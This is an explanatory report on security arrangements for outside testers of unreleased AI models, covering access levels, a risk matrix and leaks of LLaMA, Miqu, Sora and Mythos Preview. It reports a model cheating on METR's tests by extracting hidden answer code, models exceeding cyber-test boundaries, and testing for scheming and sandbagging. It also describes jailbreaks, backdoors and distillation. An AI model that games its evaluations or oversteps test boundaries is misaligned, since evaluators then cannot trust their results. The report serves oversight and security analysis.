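# Security terms for outside testers of unreleased AI models

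## Who tests AI models before release, and what are they given?

Several companies that build large AI models let outsiders test a new model before its public release. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides who may test it. An outside tester is anyone not on the developer's staff who tests the model, whether a government institute, an independent organisation or an individual. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper written with Google's support, such testers try to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, whether it deceives people or works covertly against its instructions, whether its protections hold under attack, and how much practical help it would give a malicious user.

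Much of this testing is done under voluntary agreements. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also promise to give outside evaluators sufficient access, information and time. Nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, so much depends on the terms each developer and tester agree on.

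### The testers

Governments run some of the testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, assessed 30 models in its first two years. In October 2026 the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newest models, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get access under voluntary agreements, so developers can also withhold it. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

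Evaluation organisations are independent bodies that test models for developers or for the public. METR, a nonprofit, measures, among other things, how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, and Irregular specialises in testing hacking ability. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the catalogue of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that test as a partnership with the developer. The 2025 entry for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen records no company involvement. An evaluation organisation can test a public model without the developer's involvement, but it needs the developer to give it access to an unreleased one.

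Individuals test models too. A red-teamer attacks a model on purpose to find harmful behaviour or weak protections. The best-described case of individual testing is in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this "probing" from red teaming, which stress-tests particular protections. Both raise similar security concerns because the developer is trusting a person who may not have the support of an institution's security staff.

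Developers also run early-access programs, in which researchers apply to study a model before its launch. OpenAI opened one in December 2024, inviting safety researchers to apply for access to o3, then its next reasoning model.

### What a developer can hand over

The least a developer can give a tester is a chat interface like the one customers use. An API (application programming interface) key works like a password that lets the tester's own software send prompts to the model and collect the replies, so a test of several thousand questions can run overnight. Both are forms of black-box access, in which the tester can send text and read the replies but cannot see the model's internals.

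A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and change the model. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the developer may go on training it, so a finding about it may not hold for the model that customers get. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit. Testers may still have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

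Developers build some safeguards into a public model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests, and add separate classifiers and filters that block dangerous prompts or replies. If a tester asks for help with a pathogen and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that prompt, but not whether the model has the knowledge. Developers can therefore switch off the filters or supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI had organisations in cybersecurity and biosafety test its models both with and without safeguards.

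Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers may see only a summary, but selected testers can read the raw text. This helps them catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected that it is being tested.

Token probabilities give a tester deeper access than outputs alone. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The customer sees only the token that the system picked. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who sees only outputs and asks a thousand times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of seeing that answer at least once. A tester with the probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting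 for the model to produce it. The probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and design, which makes developers reluctant to share them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. A modest amount can remove a model's trained refusals, so testers use it to find out what a determined attacker could get the model to do. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, which is called structured access. Grey-box access consists of token probabilities, limited fine-tuning and some activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text). White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients (which measure how the output would change if each weight moved slightly) and the ability to change the model. Charnock and colleagues combine these grades with information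 and time into three access levels.

Documents from the developer can matter as much as access to the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for outside assessors, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model repeatedly cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other test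 scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on information from the company whose model it was testing.

### Why an unreleased model is more sensitive

Anyone can probe a public product, so a tester's findings concern something that competitors and criminals can already examine. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and so is nearly everything it writes. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet released to the general public, and anything the tester created or discovered by using such a model.

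Testers may also have access to a more dangerous model than any customer will get. Charnock and colleagues give the extreme example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, but the risk does not depend on bad intent alone. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had run cyber evaluations in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of the test. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it is capable of.

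A bad finding before release can lead a developer to add protections or delay the launch, and both the tester and the developer know this. There is little public evidence that outside testers have delayed a launch. OpenAI writes that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name a launch that one delayed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, as recalling two occasions when the committee formally requested a delay. This shows that a safety review can delay a release, though Kolter did not attribute either delay to an outsider's finding.

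### Security in both directions

Outside testers have secrets to protect too, though discussions of tester security usually start with the risk that the developer's model will leak. An evaluation organisation may spend months writing test questions, which lose their value if they end up in the next model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without the skill. Every prompt a tester sends through an API passes through the developer's machines, so OpenAI offers "zero data retention" where a test needs it, meaning it does not store the prompts and replies. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had to protect the test answers from the model itself.

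The stakes are higher with government testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside help is particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack both the data and the expertise. A weapons specialist who asks a model about a particular step reveals that the step matters, and so has reason to worry about who at the developer can read the logs.

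Both sides therefore have to keep secrets, though the contracts mostly spell out only one side's obligations. The Forum wants testers to show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. METR (2026) describes such measures in a note on confidential information: automatic requests to confirm new logins, periodic reviews of who has access to what, and security tests and audits at least once a year.

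### What the testing is for

How much a tester needs to see depends on the job, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions. One is to confirm the developer's own work, by re-running its tests or checking whether its reasoning is sound. OpenAI used outsiders for this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its staff had fine-tuned the model adversarially to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. That exercise was too demanding for most outside groups to repeat, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response.

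Another function is independent testing, which the Forum calls robustness. Outsiders use their own methods, as METR does with its suite of software tasks, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The last function is to provide expertise or capacity that the developer's staff lack. The biology panel for GPT-5 fits this function reasonably well.

Confirmation calls for documents and perhaps a near-identical copy of the model the developer tested, while independent testing calls for more hands-on use. In every case, the Forum recommends giving only the minimum information necessary. This is standard security practice, but it doesn't settle who decides what is necessary, and in a voluntary arrangement the developer normally will. The Forum also considers its members' needs, and its three functions describe services to a developer more than a check on one. METR acknowledged this in its GPT-5.6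 Sol report, warning readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

### What the terms regulate

Terms between developers and testers can regulate depth of access, people, place, data and publication. The arrangements of autumn 2026 illustrate all five, because developers had begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

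Depth of access covers which of the versions, internals and documents described above a tester may use, and for how long. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI runs for four months. It includes selected unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some terms determine who may join the testing team and whom its members may talk to. Mother Jones (whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI) reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI in many cases approves each team member and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

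Outside testers may work from their own office, using the model through an API, or at the developer's office. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and company hardware, according to the CNA article *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Data terms set what each side may keep, where they may keep it, and how long it must stay secret. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, the duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay covered as long as they remain secret.

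The same tester can face quite different publication rules at different companies. METR needed OpenAI's review and approval before posting its report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Since October, Anthropic has let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

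## What can go wrong when an outsider gets access?

Developers and testers can't judge security terms without some idea of what might go wrong. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to identify the risks. In the taskforce's May 2026 report, Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside testing into categories and rate how much each kind of access contributes to them.

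Harm can come from adversarial exploitation, unintentional compromise or model misbehaviour. In adversarial exploitation, a state-backed group, a criminal, a competitor or an insider deliberately uses a tester's access to steal, alter or misuse the model. In unintentional compromise, nobody means any harm, as when a tester saves results in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. The damage may be just as severe, and an adversary may find the folder later. Model misbehaviour, such as scheming, comes from the model's own training or design, so it can happen without an outsider.

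The taskforce focused on attackers and accidents, and considered only how people enable or worsen them, leaving out the models' own actions. That omission matters more now than when the taskforce held its workshops in late 2025, because OpenAI has since disclosed that models went beyond the boundaries of cyber tests run by outside partners.

### The seven risks

Model theft means acquiring a working copy of the model. A thief can copy the weights, or can collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. In capability reconstruction, the adversary learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model without getting a copy of the original. The RUSI report cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI data centres. A tester who reads a developer's training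 documents could leak the same sort of knowledge without access to the weights.

Model manipulation changes the model through poisoned training data, hostile fine-tuning, the removal of safety controls or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). A safety bypass, such as a jailbreak or prompt injection, leaves the model unchanged. In a jailbreak, a user words a request in a way that gets around the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will process. The effect of a jailbreak ends with the session, whereas manipulation affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

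Accidental exposure is the release of sensitive material through human or technical error. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, whose weights became public in 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Credential compromise occurs when an adversary gets a tester's password or key and logs in as the tester. Access persistence occurs when a tester's access keeps working after the authorised period and someone exploits it. A stolen key or a forgotten account can lead to any of the other risks. The reported breach of April 2026 seems to belong with these last two risks. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

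Any of the seven can lead to weaponisation, where someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm, whether or not they got access legitimately. The report's example is a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The taskforce's matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each of these risks. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and low means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. Three rows cover what a tester can do with the model itself.

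| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |
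| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High |

### Prompting alone

Prompting is the shallowest form of access, but the matrix rates its risk of safety bypass as high because a jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts. Red-teamers produce working bypasses as part of their job. If their notes leak before the developer has fixed the weakness, other people can use the same prompts on the public product. The matrix rates the risk of accidental exposure as low for prompting but high for evaluation data and results, which have a separate row. The higher rating therefore applies once a tester writes down a serious flaw found by prompting.

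Theft is rated medium because of distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and competitors can do the same without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar accusations against six Chinese companies, saying they extracted billions of tokens from American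 models.

Outsiders can't easily check who was behind these accounts, and the accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. There is less doubt that distillation works. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on defences against distillation, cites research in which distilled models matched and sometimes surpassed the originals at a fraction of the cost, and evidence that distilled models often lose the original's safety training.

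None of this shows an approved tester copying an unreleased model. The campaigns Anthropic described relied on fraudulent accounts and resellers. But Anthropic listed security research programs among the pathways people most often exploited to set up such accounts, and it tightened its checks on those pathways. Honest testing may also be hard to distinguish from distillation. According to Anthropic, the signs of an attack are huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities. A large set of coding tests would look similar, so to catch a dishonest tester, a developer needs to know who holds the account and what test they agreed to run.

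The risk also depends on the kind of output an outsider can see. The raw chain of thought is especially valuable as training material because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tried to extract this hidden reasoning by interacting with the company's models, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations.

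OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much access to a model's reasoning helps someone copy it. OpenAI trained two versions of the same "student" model on another model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what users normally see, which includes only summaries of the reasoning. After the initial training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested, and the other student did better with smaller budgets, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). This is one company's study of its own models, and it gives only qualified support to the idea that raw reasoning makes a copy much more capable.

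OpenAI has strengthened its defences against attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. In its own automated tests, these attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But the defences do not help when a developer deliberately gives a tester the raw reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR. The matrix puts final answers, token probabilities and raw reasoning in the same row, so its medium rating for theft covers both a tester with a chat window and one who receives much better material for training a copy.

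### Reading and changing the internals

A tester who can read the weights may be able to copy them, so Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft from this access as high. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters or logs. Hurel and colleagues also rate the risk of accidental exposure as high, because one badly configured storage folder can release the weights or the details of an unpublished design. Reading the internals can help an attacker work out a more precise safety bypass, but a bypass is possible without it, which is probably why they rate that risk as medium.

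Access that lets a tester change the model has four high ratings, more than any other type of access, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest overall. A tester can strip out safety training, insert a backdoor or alter the model's behaviour directly. If the access outlasts the test, the tester can keep making changes. The rating for theft is only medium, presumably because stealing the weights requires reading them but not changing them.

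The risk in a particular test depends on which copy of the model the tester changes. If an evaluation organisation fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes that copy when the test ends, a backdoor in it does little harm because no customer ever uses it. The tester could still misuse the model during the test, because fine-tuning may have removed its refusals. The high ratings fit better where a tester's changes could reach the version that customers use, or where the tester can take the altered copy away.

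### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings are expert judgements. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Participants and other experts reviewed drafts early in 2026. Hurel and colleagues also drew on academic research and publicly reported incidents, but they describe the ratings as indicative and open to reclassification, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event on the project, lists the difficulty of telling existing threats from potential ones as a major challenge. Nobody has counted how often each threat arises in outside testing, so a developer can't turn "high" into a probability.

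The examples don't fill that gap. Only the LLaMA case involves outside researchers whom a developer had approved. For model manipulation, the taskforce chose WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built by fine-tuning an open model, although the study covers only closed models. For access persistence, it chose a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to the public, which fits accidental exposure better. Hurel and colleagues say that their examples need not come from evaluations. The examples show that such harms are possible, but they are weak evidence that testing causes them.

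The grid also doesn't fully match the rest of the report. The report's summary lists six types of access, the text seven, and the grid eight. The text puts prompting among the two types with the lowest overall risk, but in the grid prompting has a rating in seven of the eight columns, while a model's tools and outside connections have ratings in only two. Hurel and colleagues may have had good reasons for the ranking, but a reader can't derive it from the grid.

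The table also lacks a row for helpful-only models, an omission that matters more in practice. A tester prompting such a model needs no jailbreak, so the high rating for safety bypass has little relevance, and the medium rating for weaponisation looks too low.

Google's support for the project raises a fair question about bias, since a developer that prefers to keep testers out benefits from evidence that access is dangerous. But the report's recommendations support outside testing. The first one on RUSI's page for the report is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and Hurel and colleagues present their controls as a way to make deeper testing possible. I am more concerned that the report's risk categories cover threats to the model and harm to the public, but not the risk to testers that a developer will misuse their confidential questions.

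Hurel and colleagues also limited their scope to evaluation companies and independent researchers, excluding government regulators and law enforcement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a later commentary, treats access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers separately, and Hurel and colleagues' matrix mainly addresses the evaluators. For *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the Institute for Security and Technology used closed working-group meetings, a survey and interviews to build a comparable matrix of how access to a model affects the risk to individuals, groups and society. Both matrices rely heavily on expert opinion, so neither provides incident data that could test the other.

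### Harm that nobody can undo

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "severity levels", but define them by how much an access type enables a threat. The definition leaves out how large the harm would be and whether it could be reversed. They rate prompting high for safety bypass and reading internals high for theft, but the two threats call for very different responses. After a jailbreak, the developer can close the account and work on the weakness. If someone has copied the weights, closing the account won't recover the copy, and later safety updates won't reach it.

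A tester who leaves with a model's weights still has access to the model after their account expires. The column for access persistence omits this risk. It marks reading internals as "not applicable", which makes sense if persistence only means an account that stays open too long.

Revoking a tester's access to prompt a model doesn't end every risk, because a developer can't recall saved transcripts any more than stolen weights. A competitor who has collected enough transcripts can keep training a copy of the model after losing the account, and a person who has learned something dangerous from the model still knows it. But training a copy this way, known as distillation, takes further work and computing power, and the copy may fall short of the original, whereas someone who steals the weights has the complete model immediately.

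A developer that relied on the ratings alone could therefore spend too much effort on frequent, recoverable problems. Suppose a leaked login is ten times as likely as stolen weights, but the developer can shut the login down within a day. The theft could still be the greater risk, because the stolen copy might circulate for years. In its list of controls, the taskforce partly makes up for this by recommending secure enclaves (which isolate computing in protected hardware) for access to weights, and environments from which testers can't export anything.

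## What has leaked from early-access and researcher programs?

In four public cases since 2023, a restricted model reached people its developer had not approved. The weights of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model nicknamed "Miqu" leaked, so anyone could download and keep them. Unapproved users got live access to OpenAI's Sora and, reportedly, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meaning they could use the models while they stayed on someone else's servers.

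### LLaMA: weights sent to researchers

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, and offered the weights to researchers under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. It considered applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry case by case. Each approved researcher could download a complete copy of the weights.

About a week later someone posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Once researchers had the files, only the licence restricted them from sharing them. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips, according to Meta's paper on LLaMA, and anyone could now download the result. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. They cite a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who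 objected that Meta had released the model without restricting access to it.

Meta could discover the leak without an investigation because the download link was public, and someone had proposed adding it to LLaMA's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta has not publicly named the person responsible. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. It's unclear whether the leak influenced that decision, but Meta no longer had to rely on recipients to keep the weights private.

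Hurel and colleagues describe LLaMA as a model under development that Meta shared for safety work, but Meta presented it as a finished research release. The case is therefore better evidence about releasing a model to a limited audience than about testing one before launch.

### Miqu: an early customer's copy

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large language model called "miqu-1-70b" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only through an API. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

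According to Mensch, this was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with less precision to make the files smaller. This usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it working.

Mistral has not published its terms with the customer, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee broke a clear rule or whether the customer had been careless about who could copy the files. Either way, Mistral relied on the customer to control its own staff, and that control failed. Mensch announced no new restrictions and played down the loss, which a developer can do when the leaked model is already out of date. He said Mistral had distributed the model quite openly and had made good progress since, and on the Hugging Face page he jokingly suggested that the poster consider giving credit.

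### Tracing a copy by its watermark

Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark in a model's weights lets a developer recognise its own work and, if every recipient gets a different mark, tell whose copy leaked. To add one, the developer can adjust some weights slightly according to a secret pattern, or train the model to give a prearranged odd answer to a secret prompt. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida and colleagues hid such a pattern in image-recognition networks and could still read it after further training, and even after removing 65% of the weights.

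Suppose a developer marks each recipient's copy with a random pattern of 64 yes-or-no marks. A copy leaks, and although compression has damaged it, 60 of its marks match one recipient's pattern. An unrelated pattern would match at least that well only about once in 27 trillion tries, so even with 200 recipients the developer could be confident about whose copy it was.

The developer would still not know who leaked it, since an employee might have posted the files or a thief might have taken them from the customer's servers. Recipients who compare their copies may also find the differences and obscure them. A watermark only helps after a leak, though the prospect of being traced may deter someone from leaking. Miqu was watermarked and Mistral found the source of the leak, but Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether it led him to the customer.

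For live access, account records can also help trace a leak to its source, without any change to the model. If each tester has a personal key, the developer can see whose key a stranger is using. If a whole team shares a key, the developer can trace it only to the team.

### Sora: a protest by testers

OpenAI gave hundreds of artists access to Sora, its video generator, before the public launch. On 26 November 2024, some of them published a Hugging Face page that let anyone make videos with the model. In an open letter, the group accused OpenAI of using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and objected that testers needed the company's approval to share any video they made.

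OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. It said it asked the artists only to use the tool responsibly and not to share confidential details while Sora was in development.

The artists were allowed to use Sora but not to share their access, and OpenAI had apparently not technically prevented them from sharing it. Vetting might not have helped, since background checks look for past misconduct or suspicious connections, and these were real artists who developed a grievance during the program. Stricter confidentiality terms for individuals might have deterred some of them, but might also have added to the grievance.

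The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could end the strangers' access by closing the connection, but it could not recall the videos they had already made. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, less than two weeks later, which limited how much the protest could reveal before the launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview: what is confirmed and what is claimed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it through a program, Project Glasswing, to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 further organisations.

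Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. It relied on one unnamed person and documentation that Bloomberg had seen.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access to Mythos from one of its "third-party vendor environments", which are computer systems that outside suppliers use for their work with Anthropic. The spokesperson said Anthropic had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Much of Bloomberg's account could still be true, because if the vendor's staff could use unreleased models from that environment,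 an intruder there could have used them too without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration of Mythos, which is good evidence that this person could use the model in April. The public has only the source's word for when the access began, how many people had it and what they had done with it.

Sources also differ on the contractor's role. According to the longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one group member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had permission to use Anthropic models because of contract work evaluating them. The group reportedly located Mythos with the help of details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to several leading developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in using the member's credentials,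 while The Next Web says only that the contractor's employee appears to have been involved at least in part.

Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that arranged the evaluation work. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, quotes the Financial Review as saying it was unclear which vendor was involved. It is therefore uncertain whether the company that arranged the work is the vendor whose environment Anthropic was investigating.

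If the source's account is right, at least two controls failed. A contractor cleared to evaluate some of Anthropic's models could also reach Mythos, and other people could benefit from that contractor's access. The system should check each user's permission for each model, so that knowing where a model is hosted is not enough to use it. The Next Web similarly places the weakness between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and its vendor's controls.

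Monitoring may have failed as well. The source said the group had kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. A system that flags only dangerous prompts would miss this, but a check on who was logged in, and from where, might have caught it. Anthropic has not said when it first learned of the access, but its first public statement referred to "a report", which suggests the news came from outside.

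The group's account of its own conduct may be unreliable. The source said that members were curious about new models, had run no cybersecurity prompts and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, a claim repeated in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. People who admit to unauthorised access have a reason to describe it as harmless, and members of a group that hunts for unreleased models may want to exaggerate what they found. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed either claim.

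Some commentators suspected that foreign states had also gained access to Mythos. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies had not. The suspicion is reasonable, but the forum reportedly had a member with legitimate access to Anthropic's models, so its success does not show that a foreign agency had the same way in. Lindner's other argument is stronger. He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, and each additional person makes a leak more likely.

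### What happened to the investigation

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco wrote that the investigation was still under way on 22 April, and on 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. There is no public account of when that access ended, whether Anthropic dropped the vendor, or what it changed for other contractors.

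Anthropic expanded the program after the incident, admitting 150 more organisations in early June for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). It may have tightened its controls first, but no public source confirms this. In its October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic gave investors a general warning, of a kind many companies give, that hackers or insiders could gain unauthorised access to its models and other proprietary data (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

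A dispute in June 2026 is easy to confuse with the April case. The White House put export restrictions on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* also describes a dispute over an alleged jailbreak, which would be a failure of the model's safeguards and not of access control. Officials had separately become worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, according to an article posted by US Rep. Liccardo's office. If that worry was justified, the problem was Anthropic's choice of partner, since the company already had permission to use the model.

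### Which leaks could a developer reverse?

| Case | What got out | Whom the developer had trusted | What failed | How it came to light | Could the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Approved researchers | A licence with no technical barrier to copying | Public posting | No |
| Miqu, 2024 | Weights, compressed | An early-access customer | The customer's control over its staff | Public posting | No |
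| Sora, 2024 | Live access | Invited artists | Terms of use, with no effective barrier to sharing | Public protest | Yes, except for videos already made |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Live access, reportedly | A contractor's worker | Limits on which models the worker could reach | A source told Bloomberg | Yes in principle, but no public confirmation |

In both cases where weights leaked, the developer knew within days but could not recall the copies. Both developers soon had better models, which made the leaks less damaging. A better model helps limit commercial losses but does much less to limit danger, because an older model that can help someone build a weapon remains just as capable after its developer has moved on to the next version.

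A developer can revoke leaked live access only after noticing the leak. OpenAI could act within hours because the artists wanted attention, while the Mythos group wanted to keep its access and reportedly had it for two weeks before the story broke.

A developer can't make a competitor forget a leaked training method, but it can sometimes make a leaked detail useless by changing whatever the detail describes. After the Mercor breach, for example, Anthropic could have stopped hosting new models at predictable locations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor and that about four terabytes of data were allegedly stolen from the company. When that much data leaks, a developer may not know which details to change.

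Developers also leak information themselves, as in two incidents that involved no outside testers. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that details of Mythos first became public because a security lapse left them in an open database. Days later, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. A specialist quoted by Fortune (2026) worried that the code would reveal how Anthropic's internal systems worked and help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards.

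### How far four cases can take us

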